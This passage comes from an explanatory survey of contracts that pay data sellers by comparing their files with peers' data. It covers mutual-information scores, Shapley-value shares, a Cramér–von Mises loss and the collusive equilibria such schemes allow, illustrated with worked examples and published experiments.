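With the general limits, looking at the photograph adds only 2.7 to the expected payment instead of 18. The general lower limit drops with each additional data point in the files, so the problem gets worse for large datasets. This may not matter for sellers who already have their data and only need a reason not to tamper with it, but the buyer may need a very large budget for sellers who still have to collect theirs.

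### Which false reports lose money

Even a flat fee is trivially truthful, so Chen, Shen and Zheng define a stronger property, sensitivity. A contract is sensitive if a seller expects to lose money by submitting any file that gives the buyer a different posterior for θ than the true file would, provided that the other sellers' files give the correct posteriors. Changes that don't affect the posterior, such as reordering the records, don't reduce the seller's expected payment. They don't distort the buyer's conclusions about θ either, because if each file separately gives the correct posterior, all the files together do too.

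Sensitivity requires the other sellers' data to be rich enough to expose the change. Suppose a buyer wants to know whether 10%, 50% or 90% of the photographs in a pile show birds, and initially considers the three shares equally likely. A seller has two photographs from the pile, one with a bird and one without, which make 50% the most likely share. If the seller submits an empty file instead, the three shares remain equally likely.

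If the only peer has a single photograph, the honest file and the empty file imply the same forecast, a 50% chance that the peer's photograph shows a bird. The seller's expected score is zero either way, so the seller loses nothing by withholding the data. If the peer has two photographs, the honest file raises the probability that the peer has one of each kind from 29% to 37%. Its expected score is then 0.015, compared with zero for the empty file, so withholding the data loses the seller a small amount of money.

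The general condition for sensitivity uses a table with a column for each of the k possible values of θ and a row for each combination of files the other sellers could have. Each entry is the posterior probability of that column's θ given that row's files. The contract is sensitive if the table has rank k, which means that no column is a weighted sum of the others. The table can be far too large to write down, so Chen, Shen and Zheng derive a simpler test. If no two values of θ imply the same distribution for a single data point, the contract is sensitive whenever each seller's peers have at least k − 1 data points in total. With three possible shares of birds, two photographs from the peers are enough.

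Most buyers can probably meet this condition, since real files contain hundreds of records. But the condition guarantees only that lying costs the seller something, and the loss may be too small to influence anyone.

### Measurements and their average

When θ can take any value on a scale, the rank condition no longer applies, and sensitivity depends on the statistical model. Chen, Shen and Zheng prove that when the buyer wants to estimate a proportion from yes-or-no data, changing the number of yes or no answers lowers the expected score. For normal data with a known variance, such as the laboratories' readings, they conclude that the score depends only on the number of readings. It would then penalise a laboratory for copying or withholding readings, but might not penalise it for shifting them all.

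That conclusion is mistaken because their calculation leaves out a factor that depends on the average reading. Chen, Qi and colleagues derive a formula for normally distributed data that includes the averages, and with this formula the score also penalises shifts.

Suppose last year's lead concentration of 10 is again as informative as two test runs. One laboratory gets readings of 11 and 13, and the other two honestly report four readings between them. The table shows what the first laboratory should expect from different reports.

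| Report | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 11 and 13, as measured | 0.703 |
| Both readings raised by one | 0.453 |
| Both readings submitted twice | 0.561 |
| Only the 11 | 0.316 |
| Only the 13 | 0.697 |
| 12 and 12 | 0.703 |

Only the last false report escapes a penalty. It hides how much the readings vary, but it keeps their number and average, so the buyer's estimate of the concentration doesn't change. Submitting only the 13 costs the seller almost nothing, because the buyer gives a single reading less weight and arrives at the same estimate with slightly less confidence.

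The missing factor also affects the budget. Chen, Shen and Zheng state that limiting the number of readings is enough to limit the score, but in this example the score falls without limit as the other laboratories' average moves away from the first laboratory's. To limit the score, the buyer would have to accept only readings within a fixed range.

Even a reasonable range can remove most of the incentive to do the runs. If the buyer requires two readings from the first laboratory and accepts averages from 0 to 20, the possible scores run from about −158 to 42. With a share of 100 dollars, a laboratory that does its two runs expects 79.17 dollars, and one that does no runs and reports 10 twice expects 79.04. The difference is only 13 cents because most of the payment range covers combinations of readings that will almost never occur.

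### Buying data every day

A buyer who collects new data every day can avoid finding limits for each distribution. In the second contract of Chen, Shen and Zheng, the buyer pays for each day's data one day late, after comparing a seller's file from yesterday with the other sellers' files from yesterday and today. Today's files concern new facts, so comparing against them measures how well the seller's file matches unrelated data. This is similar to subtracting chance agreement between labels for different photographs.

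Let P be the sum from the one-time contract for a given pair of files. The buyer converts it into u = 1/(1 + e^(−1/P)), which always lies between 1/2 and 1 and falls as P rises. The seller's score is then

u(today) + H(u(yesterday)), where H(u) = −u ln u − (1 − u) ln(1 − u).

Both terms use the seller's file from yesterday, and only the other sellers' files change. H falls as u rises from 1/2 to 1, so a close match with yesterday's files raises the score and a close match with today's lowers it. H lies between zero and ln 2, so the score lies between 0.5 and about 1.69, whatever the distribution of the data. The buyer can use these limits to rescale any seller's payment.

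For one photograph a day from the balanced pile and a share of 100, an honest seller expects 69.3, a seller who invents labels 66.8, and a seller who reverses them 64.2. Looking at the photograph adds only about 2.5 because the limits have to work for every distribution. The second comparison also makes it less attractive for all sellers to report a bird every day. They would get 67.5 each, less than the 69.3 for honest work. Under the one-time contract with exact limits, they would get 100 each, compared with 68 for honesty.

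This payment belongs to a family that Kong and Schoenebeck introduced for forecasts. Chen, Shen and Zheng corrected an error in the original formula, which used P instead of 1/P. They also allow sellers to base each day's report on everything they have seen so far, whereas Kong and Schoenebeck assumed that a forecaster treats each task separately. The conditions for sensitivity are the same as before on every day but the last. The last day has no following day for comparison, so the buyer then uses the one-time contract or pays everyone equally.

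The facts themselves must be new each day and come from the same distribution. Fresh photographs from a large collection could meet this requirement, but a lake's lead concentration probably couldn't, because today's value is usually close to yesterday's.

### Computing the score for machine-learning data

A machine-learning model can have thousands of parameters. θ is then a long list of numbers, and the sum becomes an integral that is usually too hard to calculate. Chen, Qi and colleagues found a way around this. If two datasets D and T are independent given θ, then for any single parameter value η, the score equals

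ln [ p(η|D) p(η|T) / ( p(η) p(η|D, T) ) ].

In the photograph example, suppose two sellers both report a bird. Each report alone gives a bird a probability of 0.8, and together they give 0.64/0.68 ≈ 0.941. With η set to "bird", the fraction is 0.8 × 0.8/(0.5 × 0.941) = 1.36, the same as the sum. The fraction is also 1.36 with η set to "no bird".

In practice, the buyer trains one model on D, another on T and a third on both, then calculates the probability each assigns to η. The models must be Bayesian, meaning that they produce a probability distribution over parameters instead of a single best value. If the buyer approximates these distributions as normal, it can calculate the third from the other two. A seller with confidential records could then submit only the average and spread of its parameter estimates.

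Chen, Qi and colleagues use the score to judge methods of cleaning and selecting training data, with a test set as T, rather than to pay anyone. To check its accuracy, they built 2,000 pairs of image datasets with 50 to 100 images each and known mutual information. The rank correlation between the true and estimated rankings, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was 0.97 to 0.98 on three image collections, even with a simple logistic regression as the model. The best of the other methods reached 0.63 to 0.77.

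They also compared two ways of removing the same number of images from small training sets. One removed images with wrong labels, which should help. The other removed images until the training set matched the test set in an irrelevant feature, such as background colour, which throws away useful data. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Images | Wrong labels removed: score | Wrong labels removed: accuracy | Matched to test set: score | Matched to test set: accuracy |
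|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | +13.59 | +0.31 | −13.96 | +0.54 |
| Distorted photographs of aeroplanes and cars | +1.53 | +7.29 | −4.68 | +0.82 |
| Cats and dogs in artistic styles | +20.95 | +2.74 | −2.75 | +1.00 |

Test accuracy rose in every case, but the score fell whenever useful data were lost. However, the size of the score is a poor guide to practical value. Correcting the aeroplanes and cars improved accuracy the most but raised the score the least, so a buyer paying a fixed price per point would have paid the least for that correction.

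A third experiment used records of which of two answers to a prompt is better, a common kind of training data for language models. Chen, Qi and colleagues selected sets of 5,000 records that were deliberately varied, random or repetitive, which scored 41.0, 40.5 and 25.8 respectively. The repetitive sets gave the highest accuracy on test data from the same source (92.6%, against 92.2% for the others) but the lowest on human preferences collected from Reddit. The Reddit results ranked the three selections in the same order as the scores did, but ranged only from 57.1% to 57.6%, so this agreement is weak evidence.

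The method can fail if the datasets are too small to train a useful model, or so large that the samples overlap and are no longer independent. A poor choice of prior hardly affected the rankings but considerably changed the estimated amounts of information. The change in amounts matters more to a buyer who pays by the score than to a researcher who only wants to know which dataset is better, because the payment has to cover the seller's costs.

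### Paying more for better data

Chen, Shen and Zheng acknowledge that a dataset that leads to more accurate conclusions doesn't necessarily earn more under their contracts. The problem is clearest with two sellers, because the score treats both datasets alike. If one laboratory does eight runs and the other does two, both get the same score and payment.

Adding more sellers only partly helps. If three laboratories do eight, two and two runs and last year's figure is worth two runs, their expected scores are 0.38, 0.27 and 0.27. The first laboratory does four times as much work as either of the others, but its expected score is only about 41% higher, and rescaling reduces the difference in pay further.

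Sim and colleagues aim to combine truthfulness with fair shares. They use their logarithmic score on a hidden test set, which they call a validation set. The value of a group of sellers is the score of a model trained on their pooled data, minus the score of a model with no data. Each seller receives its Shapley value, so a seller who adds nothing to any group gets nothing, two sellers who add the same to every group get the same, and a seller who adds more gets more.

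Suppose the buyer in the two-laboratory example also has two trustworthy test runs of its own. The laboratory with eight runs then expects a share of 0.191 and the one with two runs 0.079. The larger laboratory now earns only about 2.4 times as much for four times the work, because each additional run gives the buyer less information than the one before.

Sim and colleagues prove that sharing value in this way gives sellers no new reason to lie, even though each share now depends on everyone's data. The proof requires that their conditions for a hidden test set hold and that each seller also believes the others' submissions come from the agreed statistical model. A seller's share is an average of the differences between a group's value with the seller and its value without. The seller can influence only the value with them included, and submitting honest data maximises that value on average.

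A lie also costs the liar at least as much, on average, as it costs any other seller, so lying doesn't help a seller overtake a rival. Because the Shapley values add up to the value of all the data together, no other equilibrium has a higher expected total than the honest one.

A seller with no data to submit receives no payment under this method, but an honest seller can get a negative share if the validation set is unusual. To stay within a budget, the buyer can divide the shares by a factor fixed in advance and cap each payment. However, if several reports reach the cap, the seller has no strict incentive to choose the honest one.

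In Chen, Shen and Zheng's setting, the buyer has no validation set. Sim and colleagues handle this case by randomly splitting each seller's file into a training part and a validation part. The buyer calculates Shapley values separately on each validation part, and pays each seller the sum of its values on the other sellers' parts. If a seller's own validation part also counted, the seller could raise its payment by making the two parts of its file predict each other well.

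This version is less fair because the sellers no longer face the same test. If the two laboratories each split their runs in half, the smaller one is tested against four runs and the larger one against one. A test against one run is easier to pass by luck and gives less credit for precision. The larger laboratory's expected payment is then 0.101 and the smaller one's is 0.078, so four times the work earns only 31% more. Sim and colleagues acknowledge that sellers with equal contributions may receive different payments. With many sellers, the tests would overlap more and the differences should shrink.

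Sim and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, heart disease records, power plant measurements and images of blood cells, mostly with three sellers. The first seller either submitted its true data or tried one of five tricks: submitting only half the data, falsifying outcomes, sending three copies, adding invented records, or adding noise to the measurements. On every dataset, it earned the highest average Shapley value when it submitted its true data. This was also true when they had no separate validation set and used a quarter of each seller's data instead.

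Honesty didn't always pay best when the model was wrong about how noisy the validation outcomes were. As the researchers added noise to them, sellers could sometimes earn more by submitting half their data or falsifying outcomes. Worse data make a model less confident, and the score heavily penalizes confident predictions when the outcomes are noisier than the model assumes. Small errors in the model didn't have this effect. The experiments tested only a few simple tricks, so a seller who knows the model's weaknesses might find a better one.

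Without a validation set, honest sellers' payments also depend on the quality of the other sellers' files. When the first seller added invented records, the other two earned less because part of that file was used to test their data. A hospital could therefore lose money because another hospital cheated, even though the cheating hospital would lose money too.

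## Paying for datasets by comparing distributions

A buyer who lacks the statistical model needed for the mutual-information score can compare the sellers' files directly. If all sellers draw their data from the same source, honest files should look alike, so the buyer can pay less for a file that looks different. The hard part is finding a measure of difference that a seller can't reduce by tampering with the file.

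### Comparing averages

The simplest measure is the gap between a seller's average and the average of the other sellers' data. *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) uses it for normally distributed data with a known variance σ² and an unknown mean. A seller whose readings cost c each has to deliver N readings. If the file has exactly N, the seller gets a fixed sum minus d times the squared gap, where d = cN²/σ². Cai and colleagues' squared-deviation contract gives the same d for an average of N readings, but it assumes that sellers choose only how hard to work, whereas sellers in the 2025 paper can submit any numbers.

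The proof that honesty maximizes a seller's profit has three steps. First, the payment depends only on the number of readings and their average, so a seller loses nothing by submitting exactly N. Second, however many readings the seller collected, the best average to submit is their true average. Third, d is set so that N is the most profitable number of readings to collect.

The middle step depends on how sellers handle uncertainty. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy assume that sellers have no prior and judge each strategy by its expected payment at the least favourable value of the mean. A laboratory that reports last year's lead concentration without testing risks an unlimited deduction, because the true concentration could be any value. For normally distributed data, no estimate has a smaller worst-case squared error than the plain average, so the laboratory can't improve on reporting it.

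Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, compare averages in a scheme without money, where participants receive one another's data. The further a participant's average is from the others', the more noise the scheme adds to part of what that participant receives. A real laboratory may also have a prior, such as last year's figure, and their proof calculates what a participant with a prior should submit. If the prior has variance ℓ² and the participant has n readings, each with variance σ², the participant should move each reading towards the prior mean, multiplying its distance from that mean by 1/(1 + σ²/(nℓ²)).

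For a laboratory with two runs and last year's figure, this factor is 1/2, the same shading that the squared-deviation contract encouraged. With 1,000 runs it is 0.998, so the problem almost disappears in large files. Skipping the work also becomes unprofitable, because a laboratory that owed 100 runs and reported last year's figure instead would save the cost of the runs but expect to lose 49 times as much in extra deductions.

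But normal data are a special case. Suppose a seller has to label 110 photographs, and the buyer compares the share of birds with the peers' share. The seller looks at only 100 and makes up the other ten labels, five birds and five blanks. The squared error of the resulting share averages 0.00207, whatever the true share is. For a seller who looks at all 110, it can average as much as 0.00227. Under the worst-case criterion, the seller who cheats therefore expects a higher payment for less work.

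Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy prove a weaker result for any data with bounded variance. Participants may still gain by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as the number of participants grows.

The average also leaves out most of the information in a file. This is harmless when the data are normal with a known variance, because the average then contains all of the file's information about the mean. But a seller of household incomes could submit the average income a thousand times, and a buyer studying poverty would learn nothing about it.

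### Why one seller is not enough

Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy set their contract in a market where a broker connects the sellers with several buyers and knows what each seller's readings cost. The broker would like to order everything from the cheapest seller, but a lone seller could make up the data. The broker therefore orders one reading from the second-cheapest seller, as a check, and the rest from the cheapest. One check reading is enough because the mean is the only unknown. The authors expect that models with more unknowns would need more check readings.

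They also prove two limits on every possible contract for this problem. The first is that no useful contract has a dominant strategy. A dominant strategy has to be best against every kind of peer, including idle ones. Against idle peers, invented numbers earn as much as real ones, so a dominant strategy can't involve collecting data. Cai and colleagues' contract has a useful dominant strategy only because their sellers can't change what they measured.

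The other limit applies to equilibria in which sellers submit exactly what they collected. At least two sellers must then collect data, and it costs least to have the second-cheapest seller take one reading and the cheapest take the rest. The value of the data minus the cost of collecting them therefore falls short of the ideal by at least the difference between the two sellers' costs per reading. The broker's contract falls short by exactly this amount, so no other contract does better in such an equilibrium. If a reading costs 50 dollars at the cheapest laboratory and 100 at the next cheapest, the loss is 50 dollars.

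Both limits and the sellers' incentives hold for a single buyer, but the prices are specific to the market. Each buyer's price changes with the gap between the averages, so that the buyers' total payments always equal what the sellers receive. On average, the buyers pay exactly what the data are worth to them, so the sellers keep the whole surplus. A single buyer who designs the contract could lower the fixed sums until the sellers only cover their costs.

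The payments vary a great deal, though. Suppose σ² is 1 and the buyer orders nine runs from the 50-dollar laboratory and one from the 100-dollar laboratory. The first laboratory receives 4,950 dollars minus 4,050 times the squared gap. This averages 450 dollars, which covers the cost of its nine runs. But the standard deviation is about 6,400 dollars, and the laboratory owes the buyer money 29% of the time. Most of this variation comes from noise in the single check reading. If each laboratory did five runs, the work would cost 200 dollars more, but the standard deviation of the first laboratory's payment would fall to about 700 dollars. A buyer who wants real laboratories to sign should probably pay the extra 200 dollars.

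### The Cramér–von Mises loss

Clinton and colleagues compare whole distributions instead of averages. They start from a standard statistical test called the Cramér–von Mises test. It uses each file's cumulative distribution, which gives, for any value t, the share of the file's values at or below t. The test squares the difference between two files' cumulative distributions at every data point and adds up the results.

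Using the test result directly as a penalty can encourage fabrication. A small honest file gives only a rough picture of its source, and a seller may be able to make it look more like the peers' data by adding invented values. Clinton and colleagues remove this temptation by having the buyer make the best possible prediction from the file as it is. For each seller, the buyer does the following:

1. Pool the data from all the other sellers.
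2. Draw one value T at random from the pool, as a test point.
3. Calculate the share of the remaining pool that is at or below T.
4. Use the seller's file, the test point and a prior over possible distributions to calculate the best guess of that share.
5. Charge the seller the squared difference between the guess and the actual share.

Suppose the sellers have labelled different photographs from the same pile, and the buyer's prior counts as much as four photographs, two with birds and two without. One seller submits ten labels, seven of them birds. The peers have 101 labels, one of which is the test label. If the test label is a bird (1), every label is at or below it, so the guess is certain to be right and the loss is zero. If the test label is a blank (0), the buyer guesses the share of blanks among the other 100. The prior contains two blanks, the seller's file three and the test label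 one, so the guess is six out of 15, or 40%. If 35 of the 100 labels are blanks, the loss is (0.40 − 0.35)² = 0.0025.

The guess would be 36% if the seller submitted every label twice, and 44% if the seller added five invented birds and five invented blanks. Either guess could be closer to the truth by luck, but both do worse on average because 40% is the best guess from what the seller knows. The table compares these files under the new loss and under a penalty for the gap between averages, with all figures averaged over the prior.

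| What the seller submits | Squared gap between averages | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 real labels | 0.0220 | 0.0077 |
| 10 real labels, each twice | 0.0220 | 0.0082 |
| 10 real labels, 5 invented birds, 5 invented blanks | 0.0195 | 0.0106 |
| 20 real labels | 0.0120 | 0.0050 |

The invented labels reduce the gap between averages but increase the new loss. Only real labels improve both.

The general proof works like the one for the quadratic scoring rule. Let F be the share that the buyer wants to predict, and m the best guess from the seller's true data and the test point. Any other guess g from the same information has the expected loss

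E[(F − g)²] = E[(F − m)²] + E[(m − g)²].

Any file the seller submits leads the buyer to a guess that depends only on what the seller knew and on the test point. An honest file leads to m, which makes the last term zero, so honesty is an exact equilibrium if the peers are honest and the prior is right. However, a seller loses no payment by submitting a false file that always leads to the same guess as the honest one. With normal data of known variance, for example, a laboratory could again report 12 and 12 instead of 11 and 13.

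More real data lower the expected loss because they improve the guess. Clinton and colleagues show that one more data point reduces the expected loss by the average squared change it makes to the guess. This reduction is positive unless the prior is degenerate, meaning that at some point further data stop changing the guess, for example because everyone already knows the distribution. In the photograph example, the expected loss is 0.1/(n + 5) + 0.1/z, where n is the number of the seller's labels and z is the number of peers' labels left after the buyer draws the test point.

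The loss always lies between zero and one, whatever kind of data the sellers have. A buyer with a budget of B and m sellers can therefore pay each of them (B/m)(1 − loss). No payment is negative, the total never exceeds B, and the buyer doesn't have to work out limits for each distribution, as Chen, Shen and Zheng's one-time contract required. But the incentive is still small. If B/m is 100 dollars, the seller with ten real labels expects 99.23 dollars, and a seller with an empty file expects 97.90.

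### Doing without the prior

The fourth step can be difficult in practice because few buyers could write down a prior over all possible collections of photographs, and calculating the best guess from it might take too long. Clinton and colleagues therefore offer a version that needs no prior. The buyer splits the peers' data into a test point, a group W to add to the seller's file, and a group Z for comparison. The guess is the share of the combined file that is at or below the test point.

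This raw share is not quite the best guess, so a seller might gain a little by tampering. Let n, w and z be the sizes of the seller's true file, W and Z. Clinton and colleagues prove that lying can reduce the expected loss by at most

(1/4)[1/(n + w) + 1/z].

For data that can take any value on a scale, the limit is 1/(6(n + w)). Both limits shrink as the files grow. They suggest making the topped-up file about as large as Z.

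This guarantee is limited, because the rewards for honest work shrink too. For a seller with 500 real measurements and no top-up, the limit allows a gain of up to 0.00033 from lying, while collecting another 500 real measurements would lower the expected loss by only 0.00017. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fabrication that gains the seller more than doubling the honest work would. It only shows that the gain would be small in absolute terms, and the gain grows in proportion if the buyer multiplies the loss to make effort worthwhile.

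Topping up the file also discourages sellers from duplicating their data. If the file weren't topped up, a seller who submitted everything twice would have the same loss, because the shares wouldn't change. Topping up gives the copies too much weight relative to W, which makes the guess less accurate on average. Not every comparison with peers' data discourages duplication. In one experiment by Sim and colleagues without a separate validation set, duplicated data raised the score on the other sellers' data.

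### Text, images and tables

Photographs and sentences can't be sorted from low to high, so they have no cumulative distribution. The buyer first has to apply feature maps, which are functions that each assign one number to an item, such as a photograph's average brightness. The buyer then calculates the loss for each feature and takes the average. In the version with a prior, honesty remains an equilibrium for any choice of features.

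The choice of features still determines which fabrications the buyer can detect. If brightness were the only feature, a seller could replace the photographs with grey rectangles of the right brightness. Clinton and colleagues say no way of choosing features is universally best. For text and images, they use the internal outputs of neural networks that other researchers have already trained, which capture far more about an item than brightness does.

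Comparing the columns of a table separately can miss the relations between them. Suppose a hospital sells blood pressure and cholesterol readings, and the buyer uses each column as a feature in the version without a prior. If the hospital shuffled the cholesterol column, both columns would contain the same values and the loss wouldn't change, but the relation between blood pressure and cholesterol would be gone. A buyer who cares about this relation should add a feature that combines the columns, such as their product.

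### Paying sellers to collect data

So far the sellers already had their data. Clinton and colleagues also turn the loss into a contract for data that sellers still have to collect, at a known cost of c per data point that is the same for everyone:

1. The buyer works out the total number of data points, n*, that maximises their value minus their cost. Let v be the value of n* data points.
2. The buyer asks each of the m sellers for n*/m data points.
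3. The buyer calculates how much one more data point from a seller who has met this target would reduce that seller's expected loss. Call this reduction Δ.
4. The buyer pays each seller (v/m)(1 − α × loss), where α = cm/(vΔ).

This choice of α makes one more data point worth c to a seller who has reached the target. If each additional data point reduces the expected loss by less than the one before, a seller gains by collecting up to the target and no further. The same proof as before then shows that sellers will report their data honestly. The contract requires α to be at most one, which keeps every payment between zero and v/m, so the buyer never pays more than the data are worth.

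The requirement on α can be very demanding. Suppose three sellers each label 45 photographs at two cents apiece, with the same prior as before. One more label would reduce a seller's expected loss by about 0.000039, so the buyer must deduct 510 dollars per unit of loss to make that label worth two cents to the seller. For α to be at most one, the 135 labels must be worth at least 1,530 dollars, although they cost only 2.70 dollars to produce. Even at that minimum value, each seller would receive about 508 dollars on average for 90 cents of work, and the buyer would keep almost none of the value.

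Allowing negative payments would solve the price problem, as it did for the photograph contracts. The buyer could pay each seller 2.49 dollars minus 510 times the loss. This payment would average 90 cents and give the same incentives, but a seller would owe money whenever the loss exceeded about 0.005.

Both contracts for costly data assume that costs are known. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy allow costs to differ between sellers, but say the problem would be much harder if sellers could misstate their costs as well as their data. They leave that case to future work.

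### What the experiments found

Clinton and colleagues compared their loss with penalties based on three standard tests: the ordinary Cramér–von Mises statistic, the difference between averages, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (the largest difference between two cumulative distributions). The first simulation used yes-or-no data with the same prior as the photograph example. A dishonest seller added either coin tosses or random values drawn at the rate seen in the real data. Each standard penalty was lower for at least one of these tricks than for honest reporting, while their loss was higher for both.

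The second simulation used normal data, and the seller inserted fake values between neighbouring real ones. Only the Kolmogorov–Smirnov penalty rewarded this.

The text experiment used questions that people had written about Wikipedia articles. One seller gave a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, groups of five real questions and asked it to write five more in the same style. The seller then submitted an equal mix of the real and machine-written questions. In the image experiment, a small image generator made a fake picture from each real photograph of a flower. Both experiments used the version without a prior and without a top-up. The table gives average losses.

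| Data | Penalty | Honest | With fakes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 questions | New loss | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |
| 500 questions | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.0379 | 0.0524 |
| 500 questions | Cramér–von Mises | 0.1547 | 0.8598 |
| 500 questions | Gap between averages | 0.0043 | 0.0095 |
| 1,000 flowers | New loss | 0.0002 | 0.0032 |
| 1,000 flowers | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.0290 | 0.0738 |
| 1,000 flowers | Cramér–von Mises | 0.1458 | 4.5478 |
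| 1,000 flowers | Gap between averages | 0.0157 | 0.0896 |

All four penalties caught the fakes in these two experiments, so only the proofs and the first simulation support the claim that the new loss is better than the standard tests. The two experiments show that the loss works on complicated data and that larger files make fakes easier to detect. With 2,500 questions per seller, the loss was 0.00003 for honest data and 0.0005 with fakes, a ratio of about 17 instead of four.

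These differences barely change the payment unless the buyer scales them up. If the seller received a fraction 1 − loss of 1,000 dollars, adding 500 machine-written questions would have cut the payment by 80 cents. The fakes also came from small models, and a seller could now use much stronger ones. The seller only added fakes to a complete set of real data, so the results don't show what the loss would be for someone who collected a few real items and generated the rest.

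### Honest sellers with unusual data

All these comparisons assume that every seller draws data from the same source. A hospital that treats older patients than its peers breaks this assumption without doing anything wrong.

Suppose the hospital and its peers each submit 1,000 normally distributed blood pressure readings, and the buyer uses the version without a prior, with no top-up. The hospital's expected loss would be 0.0003 if it had the same kind of patients as its peers, but it is 0.0040 if its patients' average reading is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. That is more than the loss of the seller whose file was half machine-made flowers. Collecting more readings would barely reduce the hospital's loss, because about 0.0037 of it comes from the real difference between the patients.

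The hospital could bring its loss back to 0.0003 by subtracting a fifth of a standard deviation from every reading. The contract would then be paying it to hide a fact that the buyer might want to know. If the hospital reported its true readings, it would look as if it had made them up. A hospital that knows its patients are unusual may prefer not to take part, which would leave the buyer with data on typical patients only.

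The buyer can avoid the problem when it controls the sampling. If it divides one pile of photographs among the sellers at random, or sends them bottles of water from the same lake, all their files have the same source. If the sellers are hospitals that have to use their own patients, the buyer can limit its comparisons to hospitals with similar patients, but each group then needs at least two hospitals.

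Collecting enough data to check every participant can be expensive. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies participants who can collect data from several populations at different costs and who exchange data instead of selling them. Its mechanism sometimes has to assign more collection to participants with high costs so that there are enough data to check everyone else's. The paper proves that, in the worst case, the total of costs and estimation errors in any equilibrium exceeds what honest participants could achieve by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of participants.

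The buyer could also build the differences between hospitals into the prior. The proof of honesty for the Cramér–von Mises loss only requires that the buyer's guess be the best one given the seller's true data, so it should still hold if the prior correctly describes how much patients tend to differ between hospitals. But each hospital's file would then be less useful for predicting the others', so the reward for collecting real data would be smaller. The buyer would also need to know even more before receiving the first file.

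## Coordinated, copied and invented reports

Under a contract that compares sellers' data, a seller loses money when its data differ from the rest. A hospital with unusual patients can therefore lose money on honest data, and sellers whose data are all wrong in the same way lose nothing.

In the balanced pile, the quadratic payment gives two careful sellers an average of 0.782 each, before the cost of looking. If both always report a bird, their reports always match and they get 0.898 each without looking. Neither gains by switching alone, since a seller who reports "no bird" while the other reports a bird gets only 0.538.

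The buyer can't avoid this by changing the payment amounts. Two sellers who always report a bird submit the same pair of labels as two honest sellers who have both seen one, so a payment based only on reports must be the same in both cases. According to Shnayder and colleagues, Jurca and Faltings proved in 2005 that with two sellers, one item and two labels, some uninformative equilibrium always pays more than honest reporting.

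For honesty to be a strict equilibrium when signals are positively correlated, a seller must earn more by matching the peer's report than by differing from it, whichever label the peer reports. Honest sellers sometimes disagree. If one seller changed its label to match the peer's in each of those cases, its payment would rise, and its average would be a mixture of the two payments for agreement, one for each label. Sellers can get the larger of these two payments every time by all reporting the label that earns it, so they earn more than they would by being honest.

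Adding sellers or photographs doesn't remove uninformative equilibria either. If nobody else's report depends on the photograph, looking at it can't help a seller match their reports. The buyer can instead make these equilibria pay less than honest work and hope that sellers choose the equilibrium that pays best. In economics, equilibrium selection is the question of which equilibrium people end up in.

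### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

Kong and colleagues listed every equilibrium of the original peer-prediction contract for two labels. There are between seven and nine, and the balanced pile has nine. They include always giving the same label, flipping every label, and reporting one signal honestly while sometimes misreporting the other.

In their remedy, the buyer first chooses a scoring rule under which honesty pays more than every other equilibrium except those where everyone always gives the same label. The buyer then charges a seller a penalty whenever all the other sellers give the same label. A seller can't influence its own penalty, so the penalty doesn't change anyone's best report. Sellers who all report a bird every time always pay the penalty, while honest sellers pay it only when the others all happen to agree.

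For the pile in which 10% of the photographs show a bird, one of their formulas pays 1 unit when two sellers agree on a bird, about 0.415 when they agree that there is none, and nothing when they disagree. Honest sellers then expect 0.341 each. Apart from always giving one label, the best-paying alternative yields 0.333, for example when sellers report no bird in about a quarter of the photographs where they see one. Always reporting a bird still pays 1, so the buyer needs a penalty of about 0.68, which lowers that payment to 0.32 and takes less than 0.01 from honest sellers.

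The method needs many sellers, because a small group of honest sellers would often be unanimous and pay the penalty too. Under Kong and colleagues' condition, 21 sellers per photograph are enough in this example, and their own example needs at most 30. Even 21 is far more than most buyers of labels would want to pay for. No version of the method works with two sellers. The method also requires the buyer to know the prior, and it can't distinguish honesty from flipping in the balanced pile.

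A buyer with many photographs has a cheaper defence against constant reports, because subtracting chance agreement reduces their payment to zero.

Sellers who talk to each other after looking at a photograph are harder to stop. If two sellers find that they disagree about its label, one can change their report, and both quadratic payments rise from 0.538 to 0.898. *It Takes Two* (2024), which designs peer payments for people who verify blockchain transactions, notes that colluders who can pay one another only need to raise their combined earnings. A seller who gains from the plan can compensate one who loses. Jurca and Faltings's *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014, first published in 2009) works out separate payments for several kinds of collusion, depending on whether all or only some sellers collude and whether they can transfer money.

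### Cues that cost nothing to see

Subtracting chance agreement works against sellers who ignore the photographs, but not against sellers who both base their reports on the same irrelevant feature. Suppose half the photographs have a blue sky, which has nothing to do with birds, and both sellers report "bird" whenever the sky is blue. Their reports match on every shared photograph and on half of the unrelated ones, so each seller earns 0.5 units. Honest sellers earn 0.18 units and have to search for the bird.

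Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that this problem is general. For any contract that works without knowledge of how the signals are distributed, there are situations in which sellers earn more by reporting an easily observed cue than by reporting what the buyer wants. Their motivating example is students who grade one another's essays and can see the length and the spelling mistakes at a glance.

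The proof needs only a cue that takes less effort to observe than the signal and has exactly the same distribution. The contract then pays sellers the same whether they all report the cue or all report the signal, so they do better by reporting the cue and saving the effort. Honesty is still an equilibrium, because a seller who reports the sky while the others report birds matches them only by chance, but sellers prefer the equilibrium in which they all report the cue.

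A buyer who suspects that sellers are reporting a particular cue can remove its advantage. If the cue is the sky, the buyer can group the photographs by sky and calculate chance agreement only within each group. Sellers who report the sky then match on every photograph in a group, shared or not, and earn zero, while honest sellers still earn 0.18. The payment now rewards only the information that sellers share beyond the cue, which statisticians call conditional mutual information.

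If the buyer doesn't know the cue, the sellers may have to reveal it. Kong and Schoenebeck propose this in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018), assuming that people who have done the work also know what people who haven't would say. A careful grader, for example, can usually guess the mark that a hasty grader would give. Their contract therefore asks each seller for predictions of less informed opinions as well as for the seller's own opinion, which lets the buyer treat signals that take little effort differently from those that take more. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* calls this a partial solution, and it does depend on Kong and Schoenebeck's assumption about what informed people know.

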